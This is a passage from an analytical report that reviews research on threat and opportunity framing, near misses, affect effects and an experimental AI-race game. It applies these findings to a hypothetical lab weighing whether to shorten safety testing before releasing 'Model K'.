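Newer experiments from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions also found that people were bolder when a choice was described as an opportunity than when it was described as a threat. *How shifting risk perception and amplified regret can impede innovation under threat* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2023) summarizes the results, and a later working paper, *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty* (Zürn, Buder and Unfried, 2024), gives the numbers.

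In each of two experiments, 150 American adults read six business scenarios from different industries. In three scenarios, a change in the law, demand or competition threatened the company, and in the other three it created an opportunity. For each scenario, participants decided whether the company should innovate or carry on as before. In the first experiment, they chose to innovate in 72% of the opportunity scenarios and 65% of the threat scenarios. In the second, the figures were 77% and 58%.

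Zürn and colleagues wanted to know why people didn't gamble under threat, as prospect theory says they should. Their explanation starts from the fact that doing nothing is risky too. If Var(E) is the uncertainty about the event and Var(I) is the uncertainty that innovation adds, then innovation accounts for this share of the total:

Var(I) / (Var(E) + Var(I))

Suppose both variances are 1 when the event is an opportunity, so that innovation contributes half the uncertainty. If a threat is harder to predict and has a Var(E) of 3, innovation contributes only a quarter. Innovation then looks less risky by comparison, so people who want to take a risk have less reason to choose it.

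The participants' perceptions did shift in that direction. They judged innovation to be the more uncertain option in 74% of the opportunities and 66% of the threats. But 66% is still a clear majority, so if threats made people seek risk, most of them should still have preferred to innovate. The shift might weaken that preference, but it can't explain why people innovated less.

The other proposed cause is regret. In the second experiment, participants rated how much they would regret an innovation that failed. They expected more regret under threat, and people who expected more regret were less likely to innovate. But when Zürn and colleagues controlled for regret, the effect of threat hardly changed (from −0.926 to −0.901 in their model), so regret explains very little of it. They did not ask about regret over failing to innovate, which a manager might feel strongly if the company collapsed.

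A bigger problem for studying framing is that the threat and opportunity versions described different events. A company that faces a damaging new law is worse off than one that faces a helpful law, however anyone words it. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people respond to threats, and only indirectly about how they respond when a leader *calls* something a threat. Highhouse and Yüce's wording manipulation and the two Model K memos test the effect of wording more directly.

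"Innovate" is also hard to apply to a lab, because a lab that releases a new model every few months might depart from its routine by stopping to test.

### How good news can lower the estimate of risk

An optimistic message could change how large people think a risk is, as well as whether they accept it. One way this might happen is through the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use their overall good or bad feeling about something to judge its dangers and benefits.

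Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, began by asking why people who think a technology is very beneficial usually also think it is fairly safe. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together to some extent, since people tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. The opposite pattern in people's judgments is what one would expect if both judgments came from a single feeling.

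In the first study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and chemical plants. Some had as long as they liked, and others had about five seconds per rating. The link between high benefit and low risk was somewhat stronger under time pressure, which should make people rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

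The second study is more relevant to what leaders say. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a short text about each and rated them again. Each student's texts covered only risks or only benefits. The favorable text on the benefits of nuclear power discussed fuel imports, unlimited supply and economic growth, but did not mention accidents or waste. Yet on average, students who read that the benefits were high lowered their estimates of the risk for all three technologies.

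This tendency was fairly loose. The texts moved the judgment they were about in the intended direction in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45%, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, again using a 10-point rating scale.

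| What the text described | Average change in the judgment it left out |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 (the theory predicted a rise) |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. The failure of the fourth suggests that playing down a product's benefits won't make people more alert to its dangers, even though playing up the benefits makes them less alert.

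Efendic and colleagues say that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feeling is the cause. People may reason their way to a lower risk, or they may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". For a lab, the cause may not matter much. If the chief executive spends a month telling staff that Model K will speed up medical research, some of them may come to think that the unclear cyber result is less worrying, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The five-second clock is much more extreme than a launch deadline, but it suggests that deadline pressure could make this effect stronger.

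This would also be harder to notice than a change in appetite for risk, because a committee that has talked itself into a lower estimate of the danger will sincerely describe its decision as cautious. If it had instead called the danger serious and accepted it, the danger would at least be on record. A shift of 0.62 on a 10-point scale is modest, and safety staff with detailed test results should be harder to sway than someone who has read two paragraphs about natural gas. But when the test result is ambiguous, as it is for Model K, a general impression can have more influence on their estimate.

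The Nuremberg results don't necessarily contradict this. Participants there thought innovation was *more* uncertain when the news was good, but that news was about the market, whereas Finucane and colleagues praised the technology whose risks people were judging. So "the market is growing and we can win it" might affect the perceived danger of Model K quite differently from "Model K will save lives", although both are opportunity messages.

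### What a questionnaire leaves out

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who answered online, but framing affects experts too. The 1981 paper reports the effect in physicians, and Gaines cites Kahneman's recollection that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials, who met it with "embarrassed silence". Executives at AI labs could still differ from all of these groups, particularly because they have made many similar decisions before and have strong opinions about them.

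The stakes in these experiments were mostly hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern when they repeated a version of their two-choice problem with real payoffs, so people weren't merely answering carelessly when nothing was at stake. But a classroom bet has much lower stakes than a decision that could end a career or a company. Participants also read one description once, whereas a lab's staff might hear the same message for months, or hear it from someone they no longer believe.

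A more basic limitation is that each participant decided alone, with all the relevant information on the page. Much of the threat-rigidity hypothesis is about what happens between people, which these studies could not test. No participant had to decide whether to tell a superior about an odd test result, so the studies provide no evidence about risk escalation. Participants also could not choose to run two more weeks of tests and then reconsider, which is often what a lab would do.

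In the business experiments, the danger was to the company. The disease problem involves other people's lives, but the person choosing gains nothing from either program. Neither design covers a decision like the one about Model K, in which the lab would gain from an early release and other people would bear much of the risk.

The rivals in these scenarios are also only part of the story and make no decisions, so a participant can't fall behind a rival or speed up because the rival has. Studying those situations requires an experiment built as a race, and researchers have now run one about AI.

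## Experiments on falling behind a rival and on near misses

When leaders decide whether to release Model K, they know what their rival has just done and how their own last release went. Researchers have used a game about an AI race to study the effect of a rival's actions, and experiments on near misses, some with NASA staff, to study the effect of past outcomes.

### A race between two players

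Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them at random. Each pair represented two companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

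Players also earned a few points along the way. If both played safe, each got 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

The danger was a "setback" that wiped out the winner's earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

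Suppose Ana and Ben are in the 60% group. In round one, Ana plays safe and Ben plays unsafe. Ana gets 0.6 points and is at 1 step, while Ben gets 2.4 points and is at 1.5. Both see this on their screens, along with their current setback risks, which are 0% for Ana and 60% for Ben. In round two, Ana copies Ben and both play unsafe. They get 2 points each, Ana moves to 2.5 steps and Ben to 3, and Ana's risk rises to 30% because half of her moves have been unsafe. Copying Ben keeps the gap at half a step, so Ana can catch up only in a round where she plays unsafe and he plays safe.

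The average race should last nine rounds. At that length, players who never change their approach can expect roughly these earnings:

| The player | The rival | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

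In the 10% group, unsafe play pays better whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, it pays to match the rival.

Players can do even better by exploiting a rival who always plays safe. A single unsafe move out of nine is then enough to win the whole prize, with a setback risk of only about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. Expected earnings are around 100 points in both groups, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

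### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles each participant chose, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

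Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Those players chose unsafe development 64% of the time, more often than players in the other groups. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main models. About 69% of the participants in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than risk.

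The remaining results are exploratory. The researchers hadn't committed in advance to testing for these patterns, so the patterns are more likely to be flukes. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

The strongest pattern was players' tendency to copy their rival's last move. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). This is equivalent to a 50% chance of playing unsafe rising to about 65%. These figures apply to players who had just played safe and were in an average position in the race.

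The true effect may be smaller, because some pairs probably contained two people who liked unsafe moves from the start and only seemed to copy each other. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The study's title links falling behind to greater risk-taking, but the evidence is more mixed. When both players had just played safe, each additional step ahead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risk. That result is only just significant, and it isn't significant when the model leaves out first-round behavior (−0.238, p = 0.113).

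The relationship also depends on the player's own last move. The model contains a positive interaction between position and having just played unsafe, with a coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011). For someone who has just played unsafe against a safe rival, the effect of position is therefore −0.296 + 0.466, or +0.170, and being ahead now goes with *more* unsafe play. Adding up the coefficients in the same way gives all four cases:

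| Moves in the last round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move, per step ahead |
|---|---:|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

The last three rows have no significance tests of their own, so their exact values are uncertain. But they don't fit a simple pattern in which players take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. In a simpler model without interactions, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play overall, though not significantly.

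The title has a reasonable defense. Players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so those who like such moves will tend to be in the lead, and this could hide a real effect of falling behind. The experiment can't show whether it did, because players' positions resulted from their own choices. Giving one randomly chosen player a head start would be a better test.

Even if players who are behind do take more risk, fear may not be the reason. A player who expects to lose can play unsafe without risking a setback, since only winners suffer them, and unsafe moves earn more points each round. In the 90% group, someone facing a rival who always plays unsafe would do better by staying half a step behind, which earns about 17 points, than by drawing level, which earns an expected 7. AI development is different, because a lab in second place can still cause harm, for example by releasing a model that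 helps criminals attack hospitals.

The payoffs could also explain the copying. Matching the rival is often profitable in this game, so players may have calculated correctly rather than panicked. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that used four simple strategies, and those that copied the rival often did well. When selection for higher earnings was fairly strong, the winning strategy in the 90% group was to start safe and then copy the rival. Always playing safe was not stable at any of the three risk levels.

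The maximum risk differed between groups and players' positions changed during play, but everybody read the same description of the race, so the experiment can't show whether calling it a threat or an opportunity changes anything. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it doesn't measure how much competition adds to risk-taking. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, not outsiders.

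### When luck looks like success

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. People should learn from near misses, which reveal a danger without the harm of a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suspected that people often learn the wrong lesson from them (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*).

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager similar ratings after a success and after a near miss, even though luck had prevented failure in the near miss. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

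In one study of near misses, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same data on past failures and gave some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more inclined to choose the riskier option. They felt the situation was less risky, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

This differs from the effect of good news in the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives, where people changed their stated estimates of risk. After a near miss, a safety committee could write down the same 5% risk as last time but be more comfortable with it, and there would be no sign of complacency in the paperwork.

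A harmless outcome justifies some reassurance, but usually not much. Suppose a lab's staff think it equally likely that releases like theirs carry a 1% or a 20% chance of serious harm, an average of 10.5%. One harmless release should lower that average only to about 9.5%, because a harmless release is likely in both cases.

Now suppose the staff discover that a criminal had bypassed the model's safeguards and was planning an attack, but police arrested him for something else. If such a near miss would follow 30% of releases in the dangerous case and 2% in the safer one, the estimate should rise to about 19%. Staff who hadn't discovered the plan would see only a harmless release, as the public would, and should lower their estimate slightly instead of nearly doubling it.

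### The disaster that didn't happen and the disaster that almost did

People can accurately describe the same near miss in two ways. The researchers give an example in a PreventionWeb article, where a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. The owner could conclude that the house is resilient, because it survived, or vulnerable, because only the trees saved it.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counters this effect and encourages people to take precautions. Dillon-Merrill (2020), one of the researchers, concluded that facts about costs and calculated risks may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told with those facts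 can change how people react.

Lab leaders regularly have to decide how to describe the last release when discussing the next one, and of all the experiments on wording, these come closest to that decision. The results also fit the business-scenario experiments in which threat wording made people more cautious. "It almost happened" resembles a threat frame, but the threat is to safety, so the finding doesn't show how people react to a competitive threat.

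Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from the effect of near misses. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined precautions against storms and flooding. According to Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

Most of this research comes from one group of collaborators, so independent evidence is useful. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* describes two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. When the wheel stopped close to a large penalty, people rated themselves as luckier, although they had neither won nor lost anything. The effect varied with whether the wheel stopped just short of the penalty or just past it. People made a similar error here by drawing comfort from an outcome that was nearly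 bad, although feeling lucky isn't the same as feeling safe.

### Messages that help people notice near misses

Leaders can apparently help people recognize near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which MBA students and NASA managers and contractors received subtle cues about accountability, the project's significance or avoiding risk. The cues led both groups to examine near misses more critically.

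In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen and colleagues then looked for the same thing in a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions, which BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) dates to between 1989 and 2010. NASA reported more near misses when its safety climate was stronger and when a project's stakes were higher. Each factor had a separate effect on reporting, and the two also interacted.

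The database alone can't show why the reports increased. Staff may have recognized more near misses, or they may have become more willing to report the ones they recognized. Follow-up laboratory experiments support the first explanation, since both factors made participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. Either explanation would be a good sign about risk escalation at an AI lab.

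"Climate for safety" here includes how much leaders emphasize safety relative to other goals, such as efficiency. A chief executive who praises safety but rewards only people who ship on time is unlikely to create such a climate. Madsen told BYU News that leaders have to back up what they say, because employees are very good at detecting what managers really value.

A sense of accountability made people more critical when the NASA studies asked them to judge events on a project, but it can be counterproductive after people's own close calls. In flight-simulator experiments with novices, and in pilots' own reports of dangerous incidents, pilots who had to answer to a supervisor in their organization were less likely to think about how they could have reduced the danger, and so learned less from it. An engineer who expects blame for a flaw in the last model may likewise prefer to believe that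 the flaw was never serious.

Even organizations that collect many reports can miss undramatic near misses. Madsen and his colleagues studied airlines and warned that near misses considered benign might be overlooked, Newswise reported. Madsen advised airlines to look at events that the industry once found unacceptable but now treats as normal because they happen so often. Investigators of the NASA shuttle disasters found the same pattern, now known as the normalization of deviance.

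### After a harmless release, with a rival ahead

Suppose the lab released an earlier system, Model J, while similarly unsure how much it would help hackers, and nobody has reported any harm. The rival has now launched its new model, and Model K still needs eight weeks of testing.

If the lab's staff behave like players in the race game, they will be tempted to copy the rival. But those players saw the word "UNSAFE" next to the rival's move, whereas the lab's staff see a launch date and whatever the rival chooses to publish. They may assume that a fast launch was careless. A rival that tested thoroughly but finished early could then prompt the lab to act carelessly.

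Players can also copy safe moves, since they were more likely to play safe after another player did. A lab that visibly delays a release for testing might make it somewhat easier for others to do the same, although the game gives them an obvious reason to take advantage of the delay instead.

How much copying makes sense depends on whether the real contest is like the game, where being half a step ahead won the whole prize. An AI lab that launches two months late may still keep most of its customers. If leaders tell staff that the winner will take everything and staff believe them, staff will see a stronger reason to match the rival, whether or not the claim is true. Framing could affect the race in this way, but Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test it.

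Meanwhile, Model J looks like a success. If staff judge decisions as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, the people who pushed for its release will get the credit, and those who wanted more tests will look overcautious, whether or not luck played a part. The rival's launch may add to this impression, because if a few weeks pass without visible harm, it will seem like another release that turned out fine. Staff are even less likely to hear about the rival's near misses than about their own lab's.

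The two effects could combine to change a decision that neither would change alone, although none of the experiments combined a rival with a near miss. As an invented example, suppose the lab puts the loss from a serious incident at 1,000 and the chance that skipping the test leads to one at 5%, so the expected loss from skipping is 50. If the loss from waiting is 30, the lab waits. If the rival's launch raises that loss to 45, the lab still waits. It also waits if there is no launch but, after Model J, the 5% chance feels more like 4%, so the expected loss from skipping seems to be 40. With both changes, the loss from waiting is 45 and the expected loss from skipping seems to be 40, so the lab releases the model.

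Of the two pressures, the lab can do more about the second. Before treating Model J as evidence for Model K, staff could look for attempted misuse, for safeguards that failed, and for incidents that ended for reasons unrelated to anything the lab did. If a serious search finds nothing, the lab has earned a bit of reassurance. If nobody has looked, "no visible harm" is weak evidence. The chief executive could describe the situation in either of these ways:

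> We released Model J with an open question about cyber risk, and it caused no known harm.

> We released Model J with an open question about cyber risk, and we don't know whether our safeguards or luck prevented harm.

Both can be true. The near-miss experiments suggest that the second would make staff more willing to finish testing Model K. It would be a mistake to call every uneventful release a near miss, because staff would soon stop believing it.

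A message about the importance of Model K is harder to get right. Emphasizing a project's significance helped NASA staff notice near misses, but praising a technology's benefits can lead people to think it is less risky. A chief executive who wants staff to notice near misses without underestimating the risks would probably do better to talk about what depends on Model K working safely than about the diseases it might help to cure.

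## Field studies of firms under threat and opportunity

In the experiments, one person read about a situation and made one choice. A firm responding to a threat makes at least two choices, often through different people. It decides how much money to spend on the problem and how to do the work. A newspaper can put a lot of money into a website and still run it like a print newspaper. In the best-known field study of framing, a sense of threat made firms more willing to spend money but less willing to change how they worked. At an AI lab, that could mean a bigger budget for safety tests and no change in the tests.

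### Eight newspapers and the internet

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) examines how eight newspapers responded to the internet, drawing on 62 interviews and 33 internal documents. It distinguishes two ways an established firm can fail to adapt. The firm may not change what it invests in, which Gilbert calls resource rigidity, or it may not change the processes that use the investment, which he calls routine rigidity.

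To decide whether managers saw the internet as a threat or as an opportunity, Gilbert coded their statements by the features in Dutton and Jackson's definitions: negative or positive, loss or gain, and low or high control. "The internet will take our classified ads and we can't stop it" would be an easy statement to code. "The internet will take our classified ads, but we know how to win them back" is harder, because it combines a loss with a feeling of control. (Both statements are invented.)

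At first the newspapers had good reasons to spend little online. Their readers and advertisers paid for print, and a website promised little revenue and might draw customers away from the paper. Once managers saw the internet as a threat to the newspaper itself, they invested in it. Gilbert concluded that seeing a threat was both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest by the business school ESCP of later research on the same question. This is roughly what prospect theory would predict, since managers who expected a loss took a gamble they had previously refused.

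But the same sense of threat made routines more rigid. Senior managers made more of the decisions themselves, staff experimented less, and the newspapers relied on what they already had. Their websites typically reproduced the printed paper. Staw and colleagues' threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts most of this. Gilbert showed that it and prospect theory could both be right about the same firm in the same year, because prospect theory described how the firm set its budget while threat-rigidity described how it used the money.

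Some newspapers got around the problem by setting up a separate web venture. Its managers had no print business to protect, so they could see the internet as an opportunity and try things that the newsroom would not have tried. The parent company's leaders felt threatened enough to keep funding the venture, so its managers didn't need to feel threatened themselves to get money. The company's structure helped determine who held which frame.

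Eight newspapers are too few to establish that anything is "necessary and sufficient" in general. The interviews are also open to bias. A manager who has just spent heavily on a website has a reason to describe the internet as a serious threat, so the decision to invest may have partly caused the perception that is supposed to explain it.

### Separating loss from control

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's study with extensive data collected over time from companies in German bookselling and the European mobile phone industry. They found important anomalies when they tested his theory in these settings. They then split his single scale from threat to opportunity into two, one for whether managers expected a gain or a loss and one for how much control they thought they had.

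| How managers saw the change | Did the firm redirect its money? |
|---|---|
| Imminent loss, moderate control | Yes |
| Imminent loss, very low or very high control | No |
| Gain, strong control, and an issue of particular importance | It could |

A threat isn't enough to make a firm spend (first two rows), and it isn't necessary either (last row). A likely explanation for the middle row is that people who feel helpless think spending is pointless, while people who feel fully in control don't think it's urgent.

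König and colleagues also found that routines can become rigid for a different reason. Gilbert's newspapers spent freely while their routines became more rigid. In the newer cases, expecting a loss and having little control could together make firms even more reluctant to spend, and the lack of money then made their routines more rigid. A safety team could plausibly face the same problem. Testers who can't get computing power or outside experts will probably repeat the tests they already know how to run, whatever they think of those tests.

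The first threat memo about Model K, in which a rival was about to launch and the lab could do nothing about it, combined loss with low control. So did the memo about criminals shutting down hospitals. If the replication is right, neither would be a good way to get more money for testing. A memo with a better chance would describe a loss that the lab can partly prevent:

> If the unclear cyber result is as bad as it might be, criminals could use Model K to shut down hospitals (*loss*). We might not find every weakness, but with twice as many testers we could find and fix the worst ones before release (*moderate control*).

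The replication doesn't show that this memo would work. König and colleagues derived their theory from the cases and did not test it on new ones. They also studied what managers perceived, which depends only partly on what leaders tell them. ESCP nevertheless advises managers to use either loss or gain framing to get people to commit resources, and to manage how much control those people feel they have. That advice seems reasonable but goes a step beyond the evidence.

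FORRT's catalog of replications lists König and colleagues' study as the only replication of Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* and records the outcome as mixed. The original finding that separate units make a difference held up. König and colleagues suggest this is because people in a separate unit develop their own identity, which leads them to see gains and feel in control.

Bookselling also provides a popular example of the opportunity frame. IESE Insight's *How did Barnes & Noble survive the threat of Amazon?* attributes the American chain's survival to leaders who presented Amazon's arrival as a chance to innovate. This fits the last row of the table, but it describes only one survivor, and business school articles don't usually cover bookshops that saw an opportunity and still closed.

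*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, by Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, found that only threats had the predicted effects on organizations' actions. The result held both in a model where threats and opportunities lead directly to particular actions and in one where the response also depends on the organization's characteristics.

These results needn't conflict with the replication. If managers release money in response to a perceived gain only when they feel strongly in control and think the issue is especially important, the effect could easily disappear in an average across many organizations. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and König and colleagues' cases alone can't confirm it. If opportunities have less effect than threats, a chief executive who replaces threatening language with hopeful language may remove one influence without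 adding an equally strong one.

### Fast growth and mixed feelings

AI labs are younger than the newspapers and bookshops whose income the internet threatened, and they are growing fast. *Managerial autism*, by Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, studied five Australian firms that were more like the labs, having started just before the global financial crisis and grown rapidly through it. Much of the stress in these firms came from their growth, had little to do with the crisis, and was often positive.

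Threat-rigidity theory treats rigidity as a result of threat, but Muurlink and colleagues suggest that rigidity can also cause stress. When managers of a new firm in a crisis handled staff performance rigidly and unresponsively, they were likely to create additional stress, which could in turn make them more rigid. The study covered only five firms, so it can't show how common this loop is. A lab could enter such a loop even while doing well by ordinary measures. Its staff might double in a year, so that at least half of them have never seen a release go wrong there, and managers might respond by enforcing the launch checklist more strictly and listening less to people who say it is out of date.

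Leaders of AI labs also differ from the newspaper managers in that they often describe the same technology as both very dangerous and very promising. Plambeck and Weber (2009) studied this kind of ambivalence in *CEO Ambivalence and Responses to Strategic Issues*. They surveyed 104 German chief executives, in two waves, about the 2004 enlargement of the European Union, which opened new markets to German firms and also exposed them to new competitors. Chief executives who saw the enlargement as both strongly positive and strongly negative were more likely to report that their organizations had acted in response. The actions they reported were also broader, more novel and riskier.

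Strong mixed feelings are therefore different from indifference, although both would fall in the middle of a single scale from threat to opportunity. Part of Plambeck and Weber's explanation is that an ambivalent chief executive lets more people take part in the decision. By contrast, Staw and colleagues expected threat to centralize decisions.

The chief executives reported both their own opinions and their organizations' actions, so some of the pattern could come from leaders who like to sound thoughtful and bold. The risks they took also fell mostly on their own firms. If the finding carries over, a lab leader who strongly believes in both the danger and the promise of Model K would be more likely to do something unusual with it, such as a bold release or an unusually long delay for testing. The survey doesn't show which is more likely.

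### When the outcome is safety

In all of these studies, risk-taking meant spending money or trying something new. A smaller group of studies looked at injuries, unsafe products or whether staff spoke up. None measured threat and opportunity frames as Gilbert did, but they examined related factors such as targets, pay and the purpose leaders gave for a project.

Researchers had long disagreed about whether more profitable airlines are safer. Peter Madsen argued in *Perils and Profits* (2013) that the answer depends on an airline's profit relative to its target. An airline that is about to narrowly miss its target can make up the difference by spending less on maintenance or training, and any resulting accident will probably come after the accounts close. An airline far below its target can't save enough this way to reach it.

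In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at American workplaces of firms that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts with rates at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 5–15% higher in the first group, which also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The comparison doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, but it is hard to see why else firms that just reached an arbitrary threshold would be more dangerous than firms that missed it or comfortably beat it.

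This suggests that the size of the gap matters as well as its direction for Model K. The rival will probably launch in six weeks and the test takes eight, so cutting two weeks from the test would let the lab launch at the same time. If the rival had launched six months ago, cutting two weeks would achieve much less. The pressure on a safety test may be greatest when the lab is only slightly behind, or slightly ahead and afraid of losing the lead. The message "we are behind" could describe either a small gap or a large one.

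Pay can change how a leader sees gains and losses. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, 2015) examined chief executives' stock options. An option to buy a share at $50 is worth $20 if the price rises to $70. If the price falls to $30, the option is worthless but costs its holder nothing more, while someone who bought the share at $50 has lost $20. Chief executives paid heavily in options therefore have reason to think more about possible gains than about possible losses.

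Firms whose chief executives received more of their pay in options had more product safety problems, as measured by recalls. The relationship was weaker when the chief executive had founded the firm or had long been in the job. The link could have more than one cause, since boards may give more options to leaders they already expect to be bold, and a recall partly reflects a firm's willingness to admit a problem. Still, the finding is a reason not to study speeches alone, because a leader could speak carefully about safety while being paid in a way that makes an early release look like an opportunity. Founders run several AI labs, which might weaken the effect there, though a founder whose stake is worth billions may not behave much like the founder of a medical device maker.

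Amy Edmondson's *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003) is the most useful field study of whether people raise concerns before something goes wrong, which recalls and injury rates don't show. It followed 16 hospital teams as they learned a new technique for heart surgery. Instead of opening the patient's chest, where they could see the heart, surgeons worked through a small cut between the ribs. They depended on colleagues to read monitors and report what was happening inside the patient, so a nurse or technician who noticed something odd and stayed silent could do more damage than before.

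Teams adopted the technique more successfully when members found it easy to speak up and when the surgeon coached them. The most effective leaders gave a motivating reason for the change and played down differences in power and status. In a companion article, *Framing for Learning* (2003), Edmondson contrasted surgeons who presented the project as aspirational, such as a way to help patients recover faster, with surgeons who presented it as defensive, such as a way to keep up with other hospitals. The aspirational framing was associated with successful adoption.

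This is some of the best evidence that an opportunity frame could help people escalate concerns about risk, since it comes from experts at work with patients' lives at stake. But the surgeons who talked about patients also tended to treat the other staff as partners, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. With 16 teams, a few unusual surgeons could also have a large influence on the result. The main outcome was successful use of the new technique, so a team that spoke up and concluded that its hospital should abandon the technique would have counted as a failure, even if that decision was right.

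Edmondson's finding is also in slight tension with the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives, in which hearing about a technology's benefits made people think it less risky. Both effects could occur at a lab, where staff who hear that Model K will help patients might be more willing to report an odd result but less likely to think it odd. The surgical teams had some protection against this, because a monitor showed within seconds if something was wrong. An unclear cyber test doesn't correct optimism as quickly.

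### Do a lab's safety routines bend or harden?

The newspapers Gilbert studied needed a threat to make them invest at all. AI labs don't have that problem, at least when developing new models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the opposite worry, that competition will push development ahead of safeguards and investment in safety. It notes that OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race late in development that leaves no time for adequate precautions.

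A lab therefore has at least two budgets that a threat could affect differently. A competitive threat would probably lead it to spend more on the next model, while a safety threat might lead it to spend more on testing and monitoring. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach looks like an example of the second effect, since the company began to require costly monitoring of some training. It also changed a routine, which Gilbert's theory wouldn't predict. But an actual break-in prompted that change, and a worrying memo might not have the same effect.

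It is also harder to say what rigidity means for a lab. For a newspaper, changing routines was the way to survive, so researchers could treat rigidity as a failure. A safety routine can fail by changing or by staying the same, as four possible outcomes for Model K illustrate:

| | Safer | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The routine hardens | The lab finishes its usual eight-week test although a rival has launched | The lab runs its old cyber tests on a model with new abilities |
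| The routine bends | Staff design a new test to explain the odd result | Staff cut the test to six weeks |

The field studies give some reason to expect habits to harden under threat, but they don't show which outcome is likely at a given lab. That depends on which habits the lab already has and whether its old tests still suit the new model. A researcher applying Gilbert's theory to a lab would have to record both, as well as what its leaders said.

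Some evidence of rigid safety work comes from organizations that build AI. *Organization Matters* (2025) is a qualitative, interview-style study of red teaming for generative AI, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It identifies organizational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" as causes of rigidity. When testers find a critical flaw that would require substantial changes to the product, some people may resist by opposing or delaying the changes, openly or covertly.

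*Organization Matters* argues that good red teaming meets resistance because it challenges earlier decisions about the system's design, priorities and who is accountable for what, as well as listing flaws. Finding a small flaw in Model K would be useful to almost everyone, but finding that its basic design makes it easy to misuse would be bad news for the people who chose that design, and they may also decide what happens next. The study doesn't connect this resistance to threat framing, and it could occur without any rival. A lab that blames all its rigid behavior on competition could therefore miss this internal cause.

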